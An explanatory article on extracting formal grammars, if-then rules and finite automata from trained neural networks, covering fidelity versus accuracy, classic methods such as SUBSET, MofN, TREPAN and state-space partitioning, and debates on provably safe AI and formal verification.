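# Extracting formal grammars from trained neural networks, and the role of sparsity and regularisation

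## What would it mean to turn a trained network into a formal grammar?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Once training stops, the weights determine everything the network will do, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing. Since the late 1980s, researchers have therefore tried to rewrite trained networks in forms that people can read and machines can check, such as if-then rules, automata or short programs. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the effort back to Gallant's "connectionist expert systems" of 1988, which included a routine for extracting logical rules from a simple network. When a network's input is a string of symbols, a formal grammar is the natural thing to extract. Artificial languages make good test cases because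 the experimenter knows the correct grammar before training begins.

### Languages, grammars and automata

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, with an exact rule for what belongs. For example, one language over the letters a and b contains every string that never has three b's in a row. The strings abba and bbabb belong to it, as does the empty string, but abbba does not. This language is the fourth of the Tomita grammars, seven small languages that have become the standard test set for this kind of work. Papers write it with different symbols, which doesn't change its structure. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) forbids 000, while *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) forbids aaa.

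A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that generates exactly the strings of a language. For the example, three auxiliary symbols S, T and U are enough:

- S becomes aS, or bT, or nothing
- T becomes aS, or bU, or nothing
- U becomes aS, or nothing

Starting from S, the rules produce abba through the steps aS, abT, abbU and abbaS. The symbol U appears only after two b's in a row, and it has no rule that adds a third, so no string they produce contains bbb.

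The same language has a machine that recognises it. A finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, reads a string one letter at a time, moves to a new state at each letter, and accepts or rejects according to where it ends up. For the example it needs four states, which keep count of the current run of b's:

| State | The string so far | On a, go to | On b, go to | Verdict if the string ends here |
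|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | is empty or ends in a | 0 | 1 | accept |
| 1 | ends in exactly one b | 0 | 2 | accept |
| 2 | ends in exactly two b's | 0 | dead | accept |
| dead | contains bbb | dead | dead | reject |

On abbab the machine passes through states 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 and accepts. On abbba it passes through 0, 1, 2, dead, dead and rejects.

No smaller automaton can recognise this language, because the empty string, b, bb and bbb each need their own state. Adding one b makes bb illegal but not the empty string or b. Adding two makes b illegal but not the empty string, and bbb is already illegal. If an automaton were in the same state after any two of these strings, it would have to treat every continuation of them alike. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives the general result, the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Two strings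 are equivalent if every continuation puts both in the language or both outside it. A language is regular, meaning that some finite automaton recognises it, exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings. The smallest such automaton is unique and has one state per class. A weighted automaton has numbers on its transitions and gives each string a score or a probability, whereas a DFA gives only a yes or no.

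Some simple languages are not regular. If a is an opening bracket and b is a closing one, the rule "S becomes aSbS, or nothing" generates exactly the balanced strings. This grammar is context-free. Unlike the grammar above, it allows an auxiliary symbol in the middle of a string, with other symbols after it. No finite automaton recognises this language, because after n opening brackets only n closing ones restore the balance. The strings a, aa, aaa and so on therefore all belong to different classes, so there are infinitely many classes.

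### How networks process a string

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from step to step. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, write this as two equations, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) and yₜ = g(hₜ). The function f combines the old hidden state and the new symbol into the next hidden state, and g turns a hidden state into an output, here "accept" or "reject". In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state by one table of weights and the symbol by another, adds the results, and squashes each number into a fixed range. The network closely resembles an automaton, and Marzouk puts both under one definition, a "sequential machine" with a starting state, a transition function and an output function. They differ in their states, which form a finite set in the DFA and a space of vectors in the network.

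A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, represents each symbol in the string as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates all positions at once. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a layer as two steps. Attention mixes information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. Each step adds its result to its input, so H′ = H + Attn(H) and H″ = H′ + MLP(H′), where H contains the vectors for all positions. A transformer could handle the running example by copying the two preceding letters to each position, flagging any position where all three letters are b, and gathering the flags at the end of the string. Nothing in that procedure corresponds to state 1 or state 2 of the automaton, so a short program is often more natural to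 extract from a transformer than a table of states.

### What "the network is this grammar" can mean

The most modest version of the claim is that the rules and the network agree on a sample. Zhou defines fidelity as the share of test examples on which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer, and accuracy as the share on which the rules give the right answer. The two measures differ when the network makes mistakes. Suppose a network has learned the example almost perfectly but wrongly accepts some very long strings that contain bbb. The four-state automaton rejects those strings, so it is fully accurate but slightly unfaithful. A description with perfect fidelity would have to reproduce the mistake. Zhou concluded that researchers had been confusing two projects: using a network to obtain good, readable rules, which should be judged by accuracy, and finding out how a particular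 network works, which should be judged by fidelity. In the second project, rules that outperform the network are a bad sign.

Agreement on a sample is weak evidence when the language is infinite. Wang and colleagues worked with strings of 3 to 12 symbols for Tomita 4, and only 8,184 such strings exist. A description that rejected strings only when bbb appeared in the first twelve symbols would match a perfect network on all of them but be wrong about infinitely many longer strings. Sampling long strings at random doesn't solve the problem either. Almost every random string of a hundred symbols contains bbb, so the rule "reject everything" would agree with a perfect network more than 99.9% of the time.

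Exact equivalence is the much stronger claim that the description and the network agree on every string of every length. An efficient algorithm can check this for two finite automata, but the problem is undecidable in general for an automaton and a recurrent network with idealised, unlimited-precision arithmetic.

A still stronger claim is that the network works the way the automaton does, with matching internal states and transitions. Suppose a recurrent network tracks the current run of b's and also, unnecessarily, whether the string so far has even or odd length. It gives the right answer on every string, but it has eight distinct internal states, while the minimal automaton has four. One can still map the eight onto the four by ignoring whether the length is even or odd.

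Such a map from hidden states to automaton states always exists if a recurrent network is exactly right, however it works internally. If two strings lead to the same hidden state, the network gives the same output for both after any continuation, so the strings belong to the same class and hence to the same state of the minimal automaton. Showing that a map exists therefore adds nothing to showing that the network is right. The more interesting claim is that the map is simple. For instance, the hidden states for each automaton state might form a tight, well-separated cluster that someone could find without knowing the grammar. Trained networks sometimes have this structure. Michaud and colleagues plotted about ten thousand hidden states of a network that adds binary numbers and found four tight clusters, which they matched to the four combinations of output bit and carry bit.

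It isn't always clear which of these claims a published score supports. Wang and colleagues report the extracted automaton's accuracy on a test set and, more strictly, how often extraction gives an automaton identical to the correct one. Both measures compare the automaton with the grammar that produced the data, so they don't measure its fidelity to the network. A low score on either could come from poor training as easily as from poor extraction.

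### Why size is the difficulty

Turning a trained network into a formal grammar would be trivial if the grammar only had to be exact. A real computer stores each number of the hidden state in a fixed number of bits, so the network has finitely many possible hidden states. The current state and the next symbol determine the following state, which makes the network a finite automaton by definition. Michaud and colleagues likewise observe that one could in principle write out everything a network with discrete inputs computes as look-up tables.

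The problem with these tables is their length. A small network with 20 hidden units, each stored in 16 bits, has 320 bits of hidden state, which allows 2³²⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. Many of them may be unreachable by any input string, but we can't tell from the argument how many. The weights are a far shorter description. With the simplest update rule and two input letters, the network has roughly 480 weights, which take up less than 8,000 bits. The four-state automaton fits into 20 bits, two for the target of each of its eight transitions and one for the verdict of each state. So rewriting a network as a grammar is only useful if an enormous number of hidden states are interchangeable, or nearly so, and can share one state in the description.

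Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, reached the same conclusion using logic. He proved correspondences between several classes of networks and several logical systems, and argued that for most practical purposes a symbolic system can match a network to any desired accuracy. But the symbolic system may be no easier to read than the network, and he saw no guarantee that a readable one exists. He searched a range of deep networks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold", and generally found that only the final layer could be described by rules that were both simple and accurate.

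A fourth demand, besides sample agreement, exact equivalence and matching states, is that the description be short enough to read. Researchers who work on rule extraction usually measure length by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. For automata, one would count states and transitions. A shorter description is usually less faithful to the network, and a claim to have extracted a grammar means little without knowing how large the grammar is and on which strings it agrees with the network.

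### Regularisation and sparsity

Many different settings of the weights can give the same answers on the training examples, and some will have simpler internal workings than others. Regularisation is anything added to training to favour simpler or more robust solutions, most commonly a penalty on the weights. Training ordinarily minimises a measure of error called the loss. An L1 penalty adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds λ(w₁² + w₂² + …), where the w's are the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L2 penalty pushes a weight towards zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights. The L1 penalty pushes with the same strength at any size, so a weight that does little to reduce the error can end at exactly zero. Injected noise can also act as regularisation, since it would disrupt a solution that depends on the tenth decimal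 place of a hidden unit's value. A related principle, minimum description length, scores a model by the bits needed to write it down plus the bits needed to write the data given the model.

A network has weight sparsity when most of its connections are exactly zero, and activation sparsity when only a few units are active on any one input, however many connections there are. Much current work on language models pursues activation sparsity with sparse autoencoders, which Ladner and Althoff describe as one kind of "interpretable replacement network". A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the model's internal vectors through a much wider layer, and a training penalty keeps most of that layer inactive on any given input. The few active units therefore belong to the autoencoder rather than the model, and how closely the two match is a separate question.

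Sparsity can simplify the rules that describe a network, but it does not guarantee a short description. If a unit has three incoming connections instead of three hundred, a rule for its behaviour needs only three conditions. If at most two of 20 on-off units can be active together, the number of possible patterns falls from 1,048,576 to 211. But even a single hidden unit can have many states. Suppose its update is h → h/2 + x/2, where x is 0 for the letter a and 1 for the letter b. The unit has only two weights, both small, so an L1 or L2 penalty would be small too. Yet the binary digits of h record the most recent letters of the string, one digit per letter, so with 16 bits this unit has 65,536 states. Sparse, small weights may still make a compact automaton more likely, but this has to be tested by experiment.

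### What people want extraction for

One reason to extract a grammar is to audit the network. Odense describes a system trained on hospital records to decide which patients were safe to discharge. It cleared patients with an especially deadly combination of symptoms, because such patients in the records had gone straight to emergency care and mostly survived. A readable rule could have revealed the flaw, but a test set drawn from the same records would not have. Researchers also want to learn what procedure a network has learned for a task. Marzouk's long-term aim is a "compiler" that turns weights into symbolic programs, which engineers could debug and check with ordinary software verification tools.

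Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro propose the most ambitious version of that aim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want powerful AI to run only as "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. They consider large networks too messy for such proofs and propose to replace them. They argue that networks are good at learning because their errors change smoothly with their weights, so training can improve them step by step, but that once training has found a good algorithm, conventional code could run it just as well. To produce that code, a model could write down what it knows, as human scientists do, or a separate AI could read the algorithm out of the trained weights. They worry that the first method might work only for systems already at human level, which could be too late. Their challenge problems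 therefore include automating the second method and creating a benchmark of networks trained on known algorithms, such as Quicksort, for researchers to recover from the weights.

In this plan the extracted code replaces the network, so the proof is about the code and holds whether or not the code matches the network. The code has to be faithful only enough to preserve the network's competence. Zhou would call this extraction "using" a network. An auditor who wants to know what a deployed network will do needs extraction "for" a network, which is harder to get right because any mismatch could falsely reassure the auditor.

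The plan also assumes that a compact program exists, and the direct evidence for this comes from small cases. Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues built a fully automatic pipeline that converts recurrent networks into Python programs, and it solved 32 of 62 tasks involving short lists of integers. GPT-4 Turbo, asked to write programs from examples of the same tasks, solved 30, but missed 13 that the pipeline solved. They had already excluded tasks that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the pipeline's score only measures extraction from networks that had learned their tasks.

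Tegmark has since put more emphasis on the other route. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given in November 2025, Tegmark (2025) proposed that future networks export their own knowledge as verified software, and conjectured that the fraction of its knowledge a network can export grows with its intelligence. He cited figures from *A benchmark for vericoding*, in which Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) found that off-the-shelf language models could produce code with a valid proof for 27% of specifications in Lean, 44% in Verus/Rust and 82% in Dafny, three languages built for or adapted to verification. The models were given formal specifications, and nothing was extracted from a trained network's weights, so these results do not test the conjecture.

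Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no one has a symbolic model of the world good enough to prove that a drone or a DNA synthesiser will do no harm. He gives the example of a Mars lander whose engineers verified that bugs would not crash its software, which did not rule out any of the other ways the mission could fail. He is criticising Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a later position paper that both men co-authored. The objection is strong against guarantees about the physical world but weak against grammar extraction itself, because "never accept a string containing bbb" is already a statement about symbols.

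In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and expects that some of those abilities will never be captured in code. If he is right, networks with those abilities have no short, faithful description for any method to extract. He also considers the weights of even a small language model far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle, and warns that proofs that treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact don't apply to the real system.

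*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the complaint about rounding by defining networks, including their finite-precision arithmetic, directly inside the proof assistant Lean. One can then state theorems about the network itself without extracting code first. Methods for proving properties of a network or some part of it still run only on small models, according to the survey in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). Ladner and Althoff, whose largest model has about two billion parameters, had to verify their replacement networks one layer at a time because the verifiers could not yet handle a whole model.

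## What did the first methods for extracting rules from networks achieve?

The earliest extraction methods worked on feedforward networks. A feedforward network takes a fixed number of inputs all at once, passes them through one or more layers of units and produces an answer, with no memory of earlier inputs. It can't read strings of arbitrary length, so it lends itself to if-then rules rather than a grammar. For example, if every string has exactly three letters, the language without bbb needs only one rule, "reject if the first, second and third letters are all b". In practice, researchers mostly worked with tables of medical, biological or political data.

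### Searching the inputs of one unit

Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold and squashes the difference into the range 0 to 1. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) explain that most of the early methods assume every unit in a trained network is almost fully on or almost fully off. A unit then behaves like a logical statement about its inputs. Extracting its rules means finding sets of inputs that guarantee a sum above the threshold, whatever the values of the remaining inputs.

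Take a unit A with a threshold of 12 and five on-off inputs:

| Input | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8.1 | 8.0 | 7.9 | −8.0 | 0.9 |

No single input is enough. B and C together give 16.1, but E could pull the sum down to 8.1, so this pair suffices only when E is off. If one tries every combination and discards the redundant ones, four rules remain:

- if B and C and D, then A
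- if B and C and not E, then A
- if B and D and not E, then A
- if C and D and not E, then A

F appears in none of them, because 0.9 is never enough to change the outcome.

Saito and Nakano published a method of this type in 1988. Fu's *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991) presented an algorithm called KT, which handled networks with several layers and produced rules both for and against a conclusion. Fu tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

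The search is difficult because there are so many possible combinations of inputs. The sign of a weight determines whether a rule should require that input to be on or off, but a rule can include or omit each input, so a unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ candidate rules. That is 32 for the unit above and about a million for a unit with 20 inputs. One of Towell and Shavlik's networks had 228 inputs, and a unit connected to all of them would have about 4 × 10⁶⁸ candidates. A faster search wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the resulting set of rules can itself be enormous. A unit that switches on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on needs 184,756 separate rules of this kind, none of them redundant.

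Saito and Nakano therefore allowed at most four conditions per rule. Towell and Shavlik report that this still produced more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 outputs. Their own version, SUBSET, caps the number of rules instead. They ran it on two tasks with DNA sequences. The first, which had 106 examples, was to recognise promoters, short stretches where a cell starts to read a gene. The second, for which they used 1,000 examples, was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a sequence that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. SUBSET produced 322 rules for the first task and 364 for the second, and these still disagreed with the networks on 13% and 14% of the training examples.

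### Grouping the weights

The four rules for unit A all express one idea: at least three of the conditions "B", "C", "D" and "not E" hold. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's output was full of such patterns, and designed an algorithm, MofN, to find them directly. On unit A it would go as follows:

1. Group weights of similar size, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This gives {8.1, 8.0, 7.9}, {−8.0} and {0.9}.
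2. Replace each weight with its group's average, so that B, C and D all get 8.0.
3. Drop the groups that make no difference. Without F the sum can only be −8, 0, 8, 16 or 24, and adding 0.9 never carries it across 12. A second test silences each group on every training example and drops any group whose absence never switches the unit.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
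5. Write each unit as a single weighted rule. Here it is "A if 8 × (how many of B, C and D are on) − 8 × (1 if E is on) exceeds 12".
6. Remove the numbers where possible. E being off is worth as much as one more active input, so the rule becomes "A if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}". If this step would need more than five rules, the weighted rule stays.

MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially. On the promoter task, MofN turned a network of about 3,000 links into nine rules. Most of them still contained weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik admitted that they were "somewhat murky". The rules agreed with the networks on 99% of training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. On new examples, they were about as accurate as the networks.

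These fidelity figures make the method look better than it is, because the network gets most of its training examples right. On the training examples the network got wrong, the MofN rules gave the same answer as the network only 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters. The rules captured what the network had learned correctly but few of its mistakes, which an auditor would mainly want to know about. This is partly because steps 2 to 4 alter the network before step 5 translates it.

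MofN did better on the MONK's problems, two artificial tasks about imaginary robots with six attributes. Only 432 robots are possible, so Towell and Shavlik could check every input. In the second problem, a robot belongs to the target class if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. Stating this without counting takes 15 rules of six conditions each, but with counting it takes only two conditions, "at least two" and "not at least three". Towell and Shavlik gave the networks deliberately flawed starting rules, trained the networks, and then extracted rules from them. In the first problem, MofN recovered the correct rules for four of the five kinds of flaw. In the second, seven of 15 flawed versions left the network unable to learn even its training data, but whenever the network learned the concept, MofN extracted exactly the right rules. So exact extraction was possible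 in 1993 for a small, finite set of inputs and a rule that the method could express easily.

Alexander and Mozer (1994), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, looked for a way to extract purely symbolic rules with less computation. If a unit with inputs coded as −1 and +1 computed an M-of-N rule perfectly, the N relevant weights would all be p or −p, the others would be zero, and the constant term would be (1 + N − 2M)p. They used each such set of weights as a template, calculated the value of p that brings it closest to the real weights, and picked the nearest template. A unit with 20 inputs has over 46 billion possible rules of this form, but they showed that only 110 templates need checking. Unit A, recoded for −1 and +1 inputs, is closest to the template for "3 of {B, C, D, not E}", with a squared mismatch of about half a percent.

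The promoter rule was a single line that required five matches from a list of positions. It classified 87.6% of test examples correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network. On congressional voting records and breast cancer data, the rules' accuracy was within a percentage point of the networks'. The reported results cover accuracy and how closely the template matched the weights, but not how often the rules and the network gave the same answer.

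### Questioning the network instead

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which uses the network only to label inputs and does not use its weights. TREPAN then grows a decision tree to predict those labels. A decision tree is a flowchart in which each internal node tests the input and each end point gives an answer.

An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree gets deeper, because each test divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to a node and having the network label them, so that at least 1,000 examples support the choice of each test. A test can be a single condition or an M-of-N condition, which TREPAN builds greedily from the best single condition. It expands the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where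 reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the node agrees with the network. A node that receives 30% of inputs and agrees with the network on 80% of them scores 0.06, so TREPAN expands it before one that receives 5% and agrees on half, which scores 0.025. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik stopped each tree at 15 internal nodes.

| Method | Task | Agreement with the network | Size of the description |
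|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSET | promoters (106 examples) | 87%, training examples | 322 rules, 1,582 conditions |
| SUBSET | splice junctions (1,000) | 86%, training examples | 364 rules, 1,072 conditions |
| MofN | promoters (106) | 99%, training examples | 9 rules in the published set |
| MofN | splice junctions (1,000) | 93%, training examples | fewer than 21 rules |
| TREPAN | heart disease (303) | 94.1%, test examples | 11.8 nodes on average |
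| TREPAN | promoters (468) | 85.7%, test examples | 9.2 nodes |
| TREPAN | protein-coding DNA (20,000) | 92.4%, test examples | 10.0 nodes |
| TREPAN | congressional votes (435) | 95.9%, test examples | 11.2 nodes |

The two sets of fidelity figures aren't comparable, because agreement is harder to achieve on unseen test examples. TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four tasks than trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the same examples, although the difference on promoters wasn't statistically significant. On heart disease, TREPAN's trees were 81.8% accurate and C4.5's were 71.0% accurate.

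The trees varied a lot in how well they described the network. On a task with two classes, the tree and the network disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong, so we can calculate from Craven and Shavlik's averages what share of the network's errors the tree repeated. It was about 83% for the voting records but only about 40% for promoters. Another weakness is that TREPAN generates inputs by drawing each feature separately from its own distribution, so when features are correlated, it may use part of a small tree on combinations that never occur.

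### What the networks needed first

Towell and Shavlik built their network from rules in biology textbooks, with a unit for each conclusion, large weights where a rule had a condition and very small weights everywhere else. Every hidden unit therefore had a name and a few dominant inputs before training adjusted the network. They also shrank all weights slightly after each training example, which has the same effect as a mild L2 penalty. They did this because Geoffrey Hinton had advised that it makes networks easier to interpret. The first limitation they list is that MofN needs a network of this kind. They hoped to extend it to other networks by using a training method that draws weights into clusters.

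People without textbook rules could instead train a network to be sparse. Masumi Ishikawa's structural learning with forgetting adds what amounts to an L1 penalty, so a connection decays to zero unless fitting the data keeps restoring it. A further penalty pushes hidden units towards fully on or fully off. Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu trained with a weight penalty, pruned connections as long as the network stayed accurate, and grouped each hidden unit's outputs into a few discrete values. They could then write one set of rules from the inputs to these values and another from the values to the answer. Alexander and Mozer also used such penalties, applying weight decay on the first two MONK's problems and, on a small logic problem, penalising hidden units for being neither on nor off.

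Pruning a unit from 20 inputs to four cuts the number of input subsets to search from about a million to 16. Discrete outputs matter just as much, because a rule that begins "if hidden unit 2 is on" means little if the unit's output is usually 0.6. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, describes regularisation during training as the usual response to the difficulty of searching large networks once they are trained.

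Without such preparation, the typical failure was a rule set too long to read. Saito and Nakano, for example, extracted 400 rules for one output, and Craven and Shavlik drew the same conclusion from their own earlier experiments with methods that produce only "and" rules. Neither Towell and Shavlik nor Alexander and Mozer compared rules from the same network trained with and without a penalty, so we can't tell from their results how much the penalty contributed and how much the more compact M-of-N language did. TREPAN needed no special training. Its trees were short because Craven and Shavlik capped their size, which lowered fidelity when the network was too complex for a tree of that size.

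### Criteria, and a conflict between them

By 1995 there were enough methods to need a classification. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the one that lasted. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, it compares methods on five points: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internal structure, whether it needs a special architecture or training, the quality of the rules, and how much computation it needs. The second point has had the most influence. "Decompositional" methods, such as SUBSET and MofN, extract rules unit by unit and then combine them, "pedagogical" methods, such as TREPAN, treat the network as a black box, and "eclectic" methods mix the two approaches. A 1998 extension added a fourth class, mainly for extracting automata from recurrent networks.

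Researchers judged the quality of rules by their fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. In practice, they measured comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions. Rules were consistent if those from separate training runs classified examples the same way.

Zhou reports a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, as is extracting them directly from the data. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Extraction is hard partly because two layers of threshold units can compute any formula that joins several "or" clauses with "and". Checking whether the one-line rule "never switches on" describes such a network exactly means checking that no input satisfies the formula, and satisfiability is the textbook example of a hard problem. The result concerns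 the worst case, so extraction can still be easy for networks with a suitable structure, which the penalties were meant to produce.

Zhou pointed out that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network, so rules that are more accurate than their network, as several researchers had reported, can't be fully faithful to it. Depending on its settings, one of Zhou's earlier algorithms could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy or rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy, and the standard criteria gave no way to choose between the two. He therefore separated the aim of building a good classifier from the aim of understanding a network.

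Fidelity and accuracy can conflict only on inputs that the network gets wrong, and this conflict doesn't explain most of the fidelity that the early methods lost. On the promoter task, TREPAN's tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of test examples. Craven and Shavlik's averages imply that the network was right in about 60% of those cases, so there the tree lost both fidelity and accuracy. Most of the few disagreements between MofN's promoter rules and the network must also have been on examples that the network got right. The rules matched only 10% of the network's mistakes on training examples but 99% of its answers overall, which is possible only if the network made hardly any mistakes.

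### From shallow networks to deep ones

El Mekkaoui and colleagues found many papers on rule extraction from the 1990s and fewer afterwards, which they think may reflect a general loss of interest in neural networks. Interest in rule extraction has returned in recent years along with the wider concern about interpretability. They found 81 distinct methods, most designed for networks with at most three hidden layers.

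In larger networks, the assumptions behind decompositional methods are a more serious problem than the computation they require. These methods assume that each hidden unit acts like a yes-or-no variable and stands for something meaningful. Modern networks tend to spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts, so rules about single units may be correct but uninformative. This fits Odense's finding that M-of-N rules could generally be both simple and accurate only for the final layer of deep networks.

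Researchers have still tried to scale up rule extraction. DeepRED fits decision trees to the units of each layer, prunes unimportant inputs and merges the results into rules that map inputs to outputs. Its running time could grow exponentially with depth and training set size, a problem that a later method, ECLAIRE, aimed to overcome. Another approach adds a penalty during training that pushes the network's decision boundaries towards ones a decision tree can imitate. El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that the trees extracted afterwards were better than with standard regularisation. For deep networks in general, though, they recommend black-box methods like TREPAN, and warn that these only approximate the network.

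Recent work on tabular data still closely resembles the work of 1995. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) trained ordinary feedforward networks on two medical data sets, fitted a decision tree to each network's predictions and converted the branches into rules. They then pruned the rules by measuring how much each contributed to the predictions. For breast cancer, pruning reduced 14 rules to four, which were 92% accurate, compared with 94% for the network. For diabetes, it reduced 31 rules to eight, which were 73% accurate, compared with 77% for the network. In both cases the pruned set was slightly more accurate than the full one.

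Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity in the usual way but give no figure for it, so their results show that the short rule sets classify patients fairly well, but not how closely the rules follow the networks. They also compile the rules back into a network that can't make a prediction outside them, and present this as a structural guarantee. The guarantee applies to the compiled network, so a hospital could rely on it only if it ran that network instead of the original.

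## How is a finite automaton extracted from a recurrent network?

A finite automaton can describe a network that reads strings of any length, which if-then rules over a fixed set of inputs can't do. But a recurrent network has far too many hidden states for each to become a state of the automaton, so an extraction method has to decide which of them to treat as the same. The oldest methods merge hidden states that lie close together into one state of the automaton. A later family of methods runs test strings through the network and separates two hidden states only when some continuation leads to different answers.

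### Dividing the space of hidden states

In 1989, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland found that a simple recurrent network trained on a regular language grouped its hidden states in a way that resembled an automaton. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a procedure. Their networks were "second-order", meaning that each weight multiplies the product of a hidden value and an input value, so every letter has its own table of weights for updating the hidden state. Each hidden value lies between 0 and 1. The procedure has four steps:

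1. Divide each hidden unit's range into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the space into qᴺ cells.
2. Start from the initial hidden state, feed in each letter, and record which cell the network moves to.
3. Make every newly reached cell a state of the automaton, mark it "accept" or "reject" according to the network's output, and repeat step 2 from the hidden state that first reached it. Stop when no new cells appear.
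4. Minimise the automaton by merging states that no continuation can tell apart.

Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned to accept exactly the strings that don't contain bbb. Its hidden state is near (0.1, 0.1) when the last letter was a, (0.1, 0.9) after one b, (0.9, 0.1) after two, and (0.9, 0.9) once bbb has occurred. With q = 2, these states fall into four different cells, and the procedure returns the correct four-state automaton. If the hidden state after one b were (0.1, 0.45) instead, it would share a cell with the starting state, so the procedure would find no new cell and return a one-state automaton that accepts everything. Setting q = 3 would separate the two states. Cells that are too small do less harm, because minimisation can merge redundant states, but there may be too many cells to explore.

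Giles and colleagues chose q by extracting automata with several values from several networks and picking the small automaton that appeared most often. They tested this on a random grammar that they had deliberately not looked at. They trained four networks on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, and three of them learned the training set. The same ten-state automaton appeared for q = 2, 3 and 4 in a network with six hidden units and for q = 2 in one with ten, and it was the grammar's minimal automaton. The other settings each gave a different automaton, usually with more than 100 states.

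The extracted automaton was also more accurate than the networks. On all 65,535 strings of up to 15 letters, the automaton made no errors, while each network made a few, usually on less than 1% of strings. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, describe a network that learned Tomita 1, the language of strings that contain only 1s, and made no errors on strings of up to 15 symbols. It failed on a string of 100 ones because its hidden units began to oscillate after about 30 symbols, but the automaton extracted from the network was still correct.

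An extracted automaton can be more accurate than its network because it rounds each hidden state to one of a finite number of states. The network's hidden state may be slightly wrong after each letter, and over a long string these errors can add up until the state is in the wrong region. The procedure takes the transitions from short strings, before the hidden state has drifted much, and the automaton has no intermediate values that could drift. In Zhou's terms, the automaton gains accuracy and loses fidelity, since it disagrees with the network on exactly the strings that the network gets wrong.

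Watrous and Kuhn instead plotted a histogram of each hidden unit's values and cut midway between neighbouring peaks. If one state then led to two different states on the same letter, they moved or removed cuts, and if a state contained both accepted and rejected strings, they moved or added a cut. In practice they mostly used a simpler approximation, treating two hidden states as the same if no unit's value differed by more than a threshold. They extracted a correct automaton from each of the five networks that had correctly classified every string of up to ten symbols, two each for Tomita 1 and 2 and one for Tomita 4.

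One of these networks needed a threshold of 0.1 and another needed 0.00001. It is hard to tell a good threshold from a bad one without knowing the grammar. John Kolen objected in the 1990s that the extracted automaton may depend more on how the observer divides up the network's states than on the network itself.

Equal intervals also scale badly. Christian Omlin and Giles demonstrated them in 1996 on networks with eight hidden units, which gives 256 cells for q = 2, but fifty units would give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Later researchers therefore used clustering, usually k-means, which sorts a sample of observed hidden states into k groups around k centres. The number of cells then no longer depends on the number of units, but researchers still have to choose k before extraction begins.

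### Learning the automaton from queries

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an unknown regular language from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher either confirms that a proposed automaton is correct or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher, so answering a membership query only requires running the string through the network.

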